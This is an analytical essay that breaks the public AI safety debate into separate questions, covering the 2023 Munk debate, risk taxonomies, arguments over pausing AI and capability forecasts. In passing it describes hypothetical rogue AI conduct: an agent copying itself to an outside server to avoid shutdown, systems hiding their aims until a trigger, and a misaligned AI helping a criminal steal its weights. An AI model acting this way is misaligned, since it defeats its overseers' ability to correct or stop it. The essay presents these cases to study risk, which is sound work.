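# Separating the AI Safety Debate into Its Questions and Finding the Disagreements That Matter Most

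## Why one argument about AI contains several questions

The AI safety debate is the public argument over what harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do, how likely that harm is, and what governments, companies and researchers should do about it. It reached a wide audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto, as part of the Canadian series the Munk Debates.

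Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, spoke for the motion; Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Three weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Bengio, had signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun had called the idea that AI is an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023).

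Munk Debates polls its audience before and after the speeches, and the side whose share of the vote grows wins. Karl von Wendt, a supporter of the motion, recorded the figures in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). At the start, 67 percent backed the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the closing vote by email. The first count was 61 to 39. A later one was 64 to 36, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the win to LeCun and Mitchell on a three-point swing. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email, so the swing may be noise. People who switched in opposite directions also cancel out, so more than 3 percent of the audience may have changed their opinions,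 although a Munk Debates notice (2023) said only 3 percent did.

Even a perfect count would have shown little about what the audience believed. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four speakers just before the debate, and in the recordings that The Hub published, LeCun and Mitchell answer "no" for different reasons. LeCun assumed that engineers would one day build machines more intelligent than people. He saw making them safe as an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in 1930. He argued that the machines would not want to dominate anyone, because nobody would build that desire into them, and that people would not build the machines if they could not be made safe.

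Mitchell rejected the argument at a much earlier step, telling Griffiths that present systems have no desires and that no AI in the near future would be capable or autonomous enough to replace people in general. Mitchell and LeCun also disagreed about criminals and terrorists. LeCun expected the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, to have the stronger AI. Mitchell thought bad actors were the only plausible route to disaster, but doubted even that route because a modern society has many layers of protection and AI offers no special way through them. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023) places the two in separate factions.

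LeCun's reassurance depends on engineers succeeding, while Mitchell's depends on dangerous machines being a long way off. New AI capabilities therefore affect the two arguments differently. Mitchell complained to Griffiths about a press story that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out of websites. In fact, a person had guided the model and typed in every step, and the model could not access the web at the time. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defined an AI agent as a system that plans, acts on the web and delegates tasks with little or no human oversight. Whether such a system wants anything is a separate question that web access does not answer.

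*Munk AI debate* (2023), which sides with Tegmark and Bengio, lists five ways in which the debate's speakers talked past each other. The motion contributed to the confusion by specifying neither a date nor a kind of AI. The most instructive of the five concerns the word "threat". LeCun denied that there was a threat because engineers would deal with it, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to admit that there was one so that engineers would deal with it. *Munk AI debate* compares this to fire in a city. An outside observer sees that fires rarely spread and concludes that the problem is small, while the fire chief thinks about it constantly, and neither has a fact wrong. The speakers also argued by mood and association, and they drifted from whether AI is a threat to how soon it will arrive, which policies would be good, and whether talk of extinction distracts from bias and misinformation.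 A person can answer these questions in any combination, just as many people think alcoholism is a serious problem but would vote against Prohibition.

People in the debate also confused the probabilities of different events. Von Wendt's summary of the debate at first gave 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

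### What "AI is dangerous" can mean

Somebody who calls AI dangerous may be making any of at least four claims.

The mildest criticism of AI is that it will do less good than its makers promise, and too little to justify ordinary harms such as lost jobs and bad automated decisions. The relevant evidence is how much AI contributes to economic output, science and medicine.

Another claim is that people will misuse AI, which could happen even if the AI works perfectly. Tegmark gave Griffiths the example of a mass shooter who owns a superintelligent machine that always obeys its owner. The machine would be dangerous because it obeys. This claim depends on how many people want to do great harm, how much AI adds to what they could already do, and how good the defences are.

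AI may also fail by accident, as bridges and medicines do. Failure rates, incident records and how carefully people choose where to use AI are all relevant to this risk.

The fourth claim is that AI will act against us. Bengio gave Griffiths the standard argument for it. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it survives, and more likely to survive if it controls its surroundings, including the people who might switch it off. Nobody knows how to state exactly what they want from a machine, so its goal will differ somewhat from the intended one, perhaps enough to bring it into conflict with its makers. This argument begins with a mistake in specification, which looks like an ordinary failure, and ends with a machine that resists correction, so the third and fourth claims overlap.

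These claims are separate worries, and some of them conflict. If the benefits fall short because the systems are weak, there is less reason to fear a machine takeover. A method that made AI perfectly obedient would address the fourth claim but leave the problem in the second unchanged or make it worse. Tegmark also described to Griffiths a route to disaster that fits none of the four, in which nobody is malicious and no machine malfunctions or rebels. Companies that replace their managers with AI outcompete those that do not, the same happens with armies and governments, and eventually people are neither in control nor needed.

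### The terms

"AI safety" has a broad sense and several narrow ones. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define it broadly, so that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Those harms include both biased hiring software and human extinction. They observe that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, to mean work on catastrophes from future systems or a branch of safety engineering. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses a different narrow sense, which limits safety to settings without an attacker and leaves attacks to the separate field of security.

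Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition of AI safety partly because a field's boundaries affect which researchers governments consult. They also reject the complaint that this definition is empty, since it still excludes work on justice for people whom AI has harmed and on using AI to help people flourish. How much good AI will do is therefore not an AI safety question under either definition, though nobody can decide sensibly about AI without answering it. The broad definition is still better for sorting an argument, because a narrow one excludes some of the questions before anyone has examined them.

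The other terms are simpler. The table's examples of misuse and accident are based on incidents that Casper and Mindermann describe, and the other examples are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm that a person or group brings about on purpose with the help of AI | Attackers use an AI company's model to run a largely automated set of cyberattacks. |
| Accident | Harm nobody intended, from an AI system's failure or mistake, without the system working against its overseers | A chatbot confirms a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs, and the user comes to harm. |
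| Rogue system | An AI system that pursues aims against the wishes of those responsible for it and resists correction | An AI agent copies itself to an outside server so that its developers cannot switch it off. |
| Structural risk | Harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, competition or power, with no single culprit or fault | Firms hand their decisions to AI because their rivals do, until no person steers the economy. |
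| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers | An engineered pandemic kills so many people that civilisation never returns. |
| Crux | A claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question | A voter rejects the Munk motion only because engineers will keep AI obedient, and would accept it on learning that they cannot. |

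The first four terms name causes, while "existential catastrophe" names a degree of severity. Any of the causes could produce a small harm or an existential one, so Mitchell was consistent in accepting that bad actors will do harm with AI while denying that the harm could be existential. Griffiths defined an existential risk for the speakers as the end of civilisation or a setback from which it never regains its course, but Mitchell, in reply, spoke of something that would kill essentially all of humanity. Tegmark's story of people who lose out to AI firms and AI armies fits Griffiths's definition much more easily than Mitchell's.

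*Munk AI debate* guesses that LeCun's crux is his belief that he knows in outline how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. If that design would not work, much of the rest of LeCun's case fails too, including the claim that good people will have the stronger AI, since there might be no good AI for them to have. The guess comes from an opponent, but it fits what LeCun told Griffiths, which was that he was not worried because he had a possible solution, though he had not built it and did not know whether it worked. Proof that the design fails should therefore trouble LeCun a good deal, but it would hardly affect Mitchell's position. The same commentator proposed other cruxes for Mitchell, including whether anyone can be 99 percent sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away. I doubt that resolving this question alone would change Mitchell's mind, because Mitchell also relies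 on society's resilience.

### Where the wish to separate the questions came from

People in the field had noticed well before Toronto that the argument about AI mixed several questions together. In January 2019 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, came back from a Future of Life Institute conference struck by how much the participants' reasons for caring about AI safety varied. Ngo had thought these reasons were all aspects of one idea. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six distinct arguments, any one of which a person can believe without believing the others.

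The oldest argument, from the field's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, is that a superintelligent machine will pursue some goal to the utmost, nobody can write down human values exactly, and the machine will seize control and improve itself too fast for anyone to correct it. The second is that even with a perfect statement of the goal, nobody knows how to make a machine adopt it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans want many other things. In the third, AI of a fairly familiar kind comes to run the economy because firms that stop to align it with their values lose to firms that don't, and its decisions become too complex for people to check. The fourth is that no person or institution is fit to hold so much power for so long, so even a machine that faithfully carries out its owner's values is not good enough. Ngo's fifth argument covers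 misuse and vulnerabilities, from new weapons and permanent dictatorship to software bugs in some enormous project. The last is only that AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is worth learning how to steer it.

Ngo was uneasy about the length of this list. Several arguments for a conclusion normally make it more likely, but when a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, that is a warning sign that people wanted the conclusion first. Ngo countered this concern with a comparison he credited to Beth Barnes. Someone worrying about nuclear weapons before they existed could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction far larger than expected, or political instability. The worry was sound even though the reasons for it were a jumble. I think the comparison fairly shows that a jumble of reasons need not discredit a worry,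 but it doesn't show which of the reasons are good.

Ngo based the list on conversations and sorted the arguments alone, and the post describes the categories as subjective, with significant overlap. Others have since divided the subject differently. For example, the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A deeper problem with Ngo's test is that two arguments aren't necessarily independent just because a person can believe one without the other. Most of the six assume that AI will become far more capable than it was in 2019, so most of them would weaken together if that assumption failed.

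So there are two things to find out. One is whether the debate really comes apart into questions, or whether shared causes and shared loyalties hold the answers together. The other is how to tell which disagreements matter, given that people can argue for years over a point that would change nobody's mind or plans. The work goes in this order:

1. Split the argument into questions that have their own evidence.
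2. Examine each question on that evidence.
3. Identify the kind of disagreement, since a quarrel over a definition needs different treatment from a quarrel over a forecast.
4. Check for camps, meaning groups whose members give the same answers across many questions.
5. Estimate the risk branch by branch.
6. Rank the disagreements by how far an answer to each would move people's beliefs.
7. Decide what to do, and see which of the disagreements would alter the decision.

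## Splitting the debate into questions

People divide the debate about AI safety in two main ways. Most researchers and officials sort the possible harms by cause, which is useful for preventing them. A few writers instead list the claims that the two sides dispute, which helps explain why they disagree. The choice matters because the same event can fall into quite different categories depending on the scheme, and each scheme leaves something out.

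### By cause of harm

In 2019, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division misses a great deal. Someone who thinks about misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology from them, while someone who thinks about accidents asks how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Both focus on the last step before the harm and assume that a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that in many situations it would not. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

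Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause and widen the war. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Their matching AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on a country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a country that feared losing them would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve AI at all.

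Competition also affects how people build AI. After an Uber self-driving car was in a fatal crash in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted regulation and legal liability that apply to every company, and they wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and biotechnology experts already consulted about AI.

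Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind and co-wrote its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It keeps misuse and structural risk as categories but divides accidents into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where it causes such harm unknowingly.

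"Knowingly" is used unusually broadly here, to cover any harmful output caused by something inside the system or its training. A loan-approval program biased against minorities therefore counts as misaligned, as does a chatbot that flatters its users, though neither resists anyone. "Rogue system" is a much narrower term. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, that is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the missing fact lay outside the system.

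Shah and colleagues chose the four areas according to which precautions work against each. They warn that the result is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and do not cover everything. The paper covers only misuse and misalignment, because they argue that ordinary safety engineering should deal with most mistakes and that structural risks mostly need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. This scope is reasonable for a company planning its own work, but the four areas leave a gap when used to map the public debate. The paper defines misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, so a developer that itself used AI to seize power would fit none of the four definitions well, although the paper does include entrenched dictatorship among its examples of structural risk.

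Governments have their own version. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, worked with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. They use three headings:

- Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.
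- Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society, and the report examines two of them, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted bioweapon could therefore be a systemic risk under European law but a case of malicious use in the international report. The report's 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. It did not find that the other problems had shrunk.

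With so many schemes in circulation, a team led from MIT set out to collect them, partly because people use the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to freedom from government surveillance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's database, which now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team classifies each risk once by effect, into seven domains with 24 subdomains, and once by cause. The causal classification is based on whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it came before or after the system's release.

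Asking whether a human or an AI system caused a harm, and separately whether the harm was intended, is better than sorting harms only into misuse and accident. Harm that a human intends is misuse. Harm that an AI system causes in pursuit of its own goal is roughly what people mean by a rogue system, and harm it causes without such a goal is an accident. Humans can also cause harm unintentionally, for example by rushing a release, and this is easy to overlook when the only choices are misuse and accident.

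Slattery and colleagues found that the existing frameworks attributed 42 percent of the risks to AI systems and 38 percent to human decisions. For most of the rest, the cause was either unclear in the source or attributed to the interaction between people and machines. On average, a framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. These figures reflect what the frameworks focus on. The database does not record how likely or severe any risk is, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort a new risk in the same way.

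### By disputed claim

None of these schemes was built to explain why people disagree. Steve Newman's *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* starts from the disagreements instead. Newman thinks that quarrels over AI policy often look like clashes of values but rest on unstated assumptions about facts. Those who oppose regulation generally expect AI not to be a very big deal, while those who favour it tend to expect enormous changes soon, so each side finds the other's proposals bewildering. Newman proposes five questions:

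1. **How much will AI change the world, and when?** In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar panels that captures the sun's entire output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed in the same year that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States.
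2. **Could a catastrophe come without warning?** This came up over SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California. The blogger Scott Alexander compared its opponents to people who see no need for nuclear safety because no plant has melted down yet. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to regulating a new technology on the basis of almost entirely speculative risks.
3. **Can countries cooperate to control the pace?** A policy proposal called *A Narrow Path* says that they must. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks any agreement would be unstable, because a lead of three months could be decisive.
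4. **Is the world safer if one body holds the most powerful AI, or if many do?** A single holder might become corrupt, or might itself be a misaligned AI. With many holders there could be arms races, and a terrorist group might get hold of a powerful system.
5. **Should AI systems have rights?** If they can suffer, shutting one down might be murder. Newman concedes that nobody may ever be able to settle this as a question of fact.

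Newman can point to opposing views on each question and explain which policies depend on the answer, and the taxonomies do neither. But misuse, accidents and rogue systems appear in this list only as examples, under the questions about warning and about who holds power, so someone could answer all five questions without revealing whether they fear terrorists or rogue systems more.

An engineered pandemic shows how far the schemes diverge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss this example, so their row in the table is inferred from their definitions.

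| Scheme | Where an engineered pandemic goes |
|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, if someone releases the pathogen on purpose. A structural view would ask why the means of making it had spread so widely. |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, if a user asks for help with an attack. A mistake, if an AI doing research creates something deadly without realising the danger. |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, under biological and chemical risks |
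| Slattery and colleagues | By effect, malicious actors and misuse, under weapons and mass harm. By cause, a deliberate human act after the AI's release. |
| Newman | The question of whether a catastrophe could come without warning. If terrorists are responsible, it also bears on whether many parties should hold powerful AI. |

Schemes based on cause classify the pandemic mainly by who intended what, while Newman's classifies it by whether anyone would foresee it. A virologist who thinks AI gives terrorists little help and a policy analyst who thinks a failed attack would give the world time to respond may both say the danger is exaggerated. But only the virologist's view is about misuse itself, and evidence that would change the virologist's mind might not change the analyst's.

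### Four tests of a good split

A useful split should do what both kinds of scheme do well. Four tests help to judge one:

1. Somebody denies it. Each question can be put as a claim that real people reject.
2. It has its own evidence. Some finding would bear on this question much more than on the others.
3. It has its own remedies. A different answer would call for different action.
4. It can be answered alone. A person can take a view on it while the other questions stay open.

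"Misuse" fails the first test because it is a heading and makes no claim that anyone could deny. "AI will let small groups kill far more people than they could without it" passes, since Melanie Mitchell came close to denying it in her interview before the Munk debate. Newman's questions also pass easily.

"Malfunctions" is the weakest of the headings at grouping questions that the same evidence can answer. We can learn something about chatbots' reliability from how often they invent facts, but very little about whether a future system would resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues in effect admit this difference by giving unreliability and loss of control separate sections. They describe unreliability as a present problem, and loss of control as something the systems of early 2026 could not yet cause.

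The DeepMind areas do best on remedies, as one would expect given how the authors chose them.

The fourth test is the hardest to pass. If Cowen's guess about growth is roughly right, AI is unlikely to produce a sudden catastrophe on the scale that Newman describes, so answering the question about impact partly settles the question about warning. The usual solution is to make the question conditional. For example, if an AI system could give any amateur the advice of an expert virologist, could a small group cause a pandemic, or would a lack of laboratory skills and equipment still stop them? Someone who doubts that such a system will exist soon can still answer that question.

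The questions about benefits, misuse, accidents and rogue systems do reasonably well on all four tests when stated this way. The fourth test concerns only what a person can consistently believe, so people's actual answers may still be correlated.

### An example: "AI development should be paused"

Newman suggests asking what a writer must believe for a policy to make sense. The first thing to settle is what the policy is, because "pause" can mean anything from one company's delaying one model to a worldwide ban on research. Take a middling version, in which all companies stop training more capable models for several years. Someone who supports it on grounds of safety has to believe roughly the following:

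1. Without a pause, AI will soon become much more capable.
2. The new systems would do grave harm, whether through misuse, through accidents or by going rogue.
3. The danger will not become clear early enough for people to stop later.
4. People would use the extra time to make AI safer.
5. Enough companies and countries would comply.
6. The harm avoided matters more than the benefits delayed.

Cowen's forecast of modest growth is a reason to doubt the first claim, and Ball challenges the third by demanding evidence of specific dangers.

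The second claim needs more care than it usually gets, because a technology can be safe for some people to use and dangerous for others. *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* puts technologies on a scale of four levels. The first level contains the deadliest pathogens and weapons. The essay connects a halt to AI development only with this level, where even the most carefully designed system would take over the world. The second contains airliners and power plants, which trained professionals can operate safely. If AI is at this level, a few companies could develop it and control who uses it. The third contains cars, which most people can drive after some instruction. For AI at this level, the main worry is a terrorist or a mad scientist. Everyday household goods are at the fourth. The scale explains how one person can say "AI is safe" and another "AI is dangerous" when both are right.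 It doesn't fully settle whether to pause, though, because if professionals could learn to handle AI safely but have not learned yet, there is still a case for waiting until they do.

People discuss the fourth claim less than the others, although it is important. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because human overseers will not be able to keep up. If they are right, a pause would delay some of the tools that safety researchers need. A supporter of a pause could answer that new laws, new institutions and a better understanding of existing models do not have to wait for stronger AI.

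Aschenbrenner disputes the fifth claim. Like many supporters of a pause, he expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, but he concludes that the United States and its allies should race ahead and then negotiate from a position of strength. Someone who shares Cowen's forecast and someone who shares Aschenbrenner's could both vote against a pause. Evidence of faster progress would weaken the first person's objection and might make the second more eager to race.

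The sixth claim combines a forecast with a value judgement. Shah and colleagues observe that AGI would do no harm if nobody built it, but they think its benefits would be so large that anyone proposing to give them up needs significant evidence.

The case for this version of a pause needs nearly all six claims, so an opponent may have to refute only one. But the second claim includes three routes to harm, and any one of them is enough to support it. Even if someone proved that AI will never go rogue, a supporter could still point to misuse and accidents. Refuting a claim may also change the proposal without ending the argument. A supporter who came to doubt the third claim could ask companies to promise to stop if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. The claims are also partly connected, because governments would be more likely to comply with a pause if they were convinced of the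 danger.

### Does competition break the categories?

David Krueger's *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) argues against the oldest of these divisions. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, expects companies to release AI recklessly because other people bear most of the risk, as with climate change. He thinks "misuse" is the wrong word for this, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But he also thinks people who accept some risk of disaster in exchange for a large personal benefit should not be able to call the result an accident, because the word suggests to him that nobody could have foreseen it. He later added that his main objection is to treating the two terms as the only options.

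Part of the dispute is about whether the word "accident" excuses people, and settling that would not change anyone's forecast. Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's plan, replied in the comments on Krueger's post that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that suggests no particular person or company did wrong. Another commenter pointed out that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. On the other side, somebody noted that road-safety specialists have been giving up the word "accident" because it seems to excuse people.

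A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* described a finer scale that lawyers use. It runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to pure accident. Krueger's scenarios belong in the middle of this scale, and classifying them as either misuse or accident puts them at one end or the other.

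Krueger also claims that the large majority of the existential risk from AI is structural. But the primer he recommends, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues against putting the claim in that form. It treats structure mainly as a perspective that people can take on any risk. Suppose researchers release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and a propagandist uses it to spread lies. The propagandist has bad intentions and the researchers have bad incentives, so the case is both misuse and structural. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the total risk is structural. The paper suggests asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures.

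Krueger's claim is stronger in that form, and it passes the four tests. Someone would have reason to deny it if they thought the technical problem was so hard that even a careful company with no rivals would fail. The Uber crash supports the claim, since the pressure to look good against competitors did more damage than the car's vision system. The split should therefore include structure as a question about misuse, accidents and rogue systems. It should also include structure as a separate question for cases like the one Max Tegmark described before the Munk debate, where every company acts competently and without malice and people still lose control.

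Defenders of the older categories say that rough categories are good enough for many purposes. One of Krueger's commenters has found that newcomers who hear about extinction from AI assume that somebody must want it to happen, and still assume it after many explanations. Separating what the builders wanted from what they got corrects this. The categories also help identify different remedies, even where they overlap. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist, but it does nothing about a company that releases a model too early. In mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI recruiting a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), Shah and colleagues would apply precautions against both misuse and misalignment.

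### Does it matter whether the human or the AI is in charge?

Richard Ngo, whose 2019 list separated six arguments for AI safety, has since suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, two of the main categories of AI risk. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2025), he noted that the other speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but all included these two.

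Part of his argument is technical. While AI is a tool, a person misusing it is quite different from an AI misbehaving. But misusing an AI agent mostly means telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that first instruction, the two cases may look much the same, and so may the defences. Developers need much the same equipment to watch for bad behaviour by the AI as for bad behaviour by users. An AI that hides its aims until the right moment is hard to detect for the same reason as one with a secret trigger planted in it, because in both cases an unusual input sets off a complete change in behaviour.

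His other argument is about power. Ngo thinks that military programmes probably build most of the worst bioweapons. People usually treat bioweapons as a problem of misuse by terrorists instead, and conclude that companies should not release powerful models for anyone to download. Ngo's view could reverse that conclusion, because states will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish it, and everyone else might need open models to defend themselves. Power matters for misalignment too. A rogue system on one server in the Bahamas is a much smaller problem than one deployed to a million people or throughout a major military. Ngo would therefore ask about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and he thinks it usually matters little which members are in charge.

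The argument about power is the better of the two. It shows that "Will people misuse AI?" should be split further, into one question about governments and another about small groups, because both the answer and the remedy may differ.

The technical argument is weaker. DeepMind's plan uses monitoring and security against both misuse and misalignment, as Ngo would predict. But whether a user asked for the harm still matters for some remedies. Vetting users cannot prevent harm that no user asked for, and making an AI obedient does not protect against a malicious user. Ngo's replacement for the distinction also leaves out accidents in which nobody seeks power, and people will disagree about which attempts to gain power are illegitimate.

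### Remedies that help with one question and hurt with another

A remedy can look good or bad depending on the question someone has in mind. For example, Shah and colleagues propose restricting access to the most dangerous abilities to approved users and purposes. The opposite policy is to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model released this way and that its safeguards are easier to remove, though it also greatly helps researchers and companies without much money. If the question is whether a small group could use AI to kill many people, restricting access should help.

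The same restriction may increase the risk that a few people gain power over everyone else, because those who decide on access also control the strongest systems. According to Newman, much depends on whether AI favours attack or defence. If it favours defence, many countries could hold powerful systems and protect themselves from one another. If it favours attack, wide access would be dangerous, because one misused or rogue system might defeat all its rivals by surprise. So two people may agree on every fact about terrorists and still disagree about publishing weights, because one worries more about states.

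The same conflict affects alignment, the effort to make AI try to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) begins with the worry Bengio described to Griffiths, that a misaligned AGI would seek power. Aligning the AGI would remove that motive, but it would also make the AGI much more useful to a would-be dictator than one nobody can steer. If an AGI is strong enough to dominate humanity and does whatever its controllers want, its controllers can dominate humanity too.

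The authors do not think the conflict is inevitable, because it depends largely on whom the AI serves. An AGI aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally would have no outsiders to sacrifice. Today's methods are far from achieving that. Companies typically train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone who wants dangerous information. Harmlessness counteracts this, but a small amount of further training can remove that harmlessness.

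How much danger such methods add again depends on access. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it, but retraining a model requires deeper access, and changing its internal workings directly requires the developer's access or published weights. For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want alignment research to come with better resistance to trickery, methods for containing an AI whose aims may be wrong, and above all good governance.

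## How capable AI will become, how soon, and what good it will do

The case for a pause began with a claim about capability, because the size of the benefits and of every risk depends on what AI systems can do. The speed of progress also determines how long governments, companies and researchers have to prepare.

People who expect AI to progress at different speeds may disagree about both its benefits and its risks, even if they agree on everything else. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's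 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress.

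In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, picks out three technical disputes within the argument about capability: how far current methods can go, how much AI can speed up AI research, and whether future AI will still be a tool.

### How far current methods can go

Since 2018, developers have kept building on the same basic kind of system, a neural network that first learns to predict text. Toner saw good arguments both that they could keep improving it and that they would have to start again from something different. Most progress in the previous decade had come from small and medium-sized improvements, so more of them might be enough. Researchers had also barely begun to scale up new kinds of training, such as training in step-by-step reasoning.

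But models still invented facts, rarely detected their own errors, and could not reliably repeat their best performances. They also could not learn on the job. An employee can recall a relevant conversation from six months ago, but a model learns in one long training run, and afterwards the only new information it can use is what someone gives it.

People read the same chart as evidence for both views. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks and finds the longest tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In 2025 that length was doubling every seven months. If the trend continued, AI systems would be able to complete month-long tasks by 2030. Sceptics replied that the success rate on the chart was only 50 percent, and that results on isolated software problems are weak evidence about ordinary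 work.

The sceptics' complaint about the success rate has become less convincing. In a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

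Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year later LEAP's experts were less cautious, giving a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's system solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, but it reached 94 percent by September. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated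 progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

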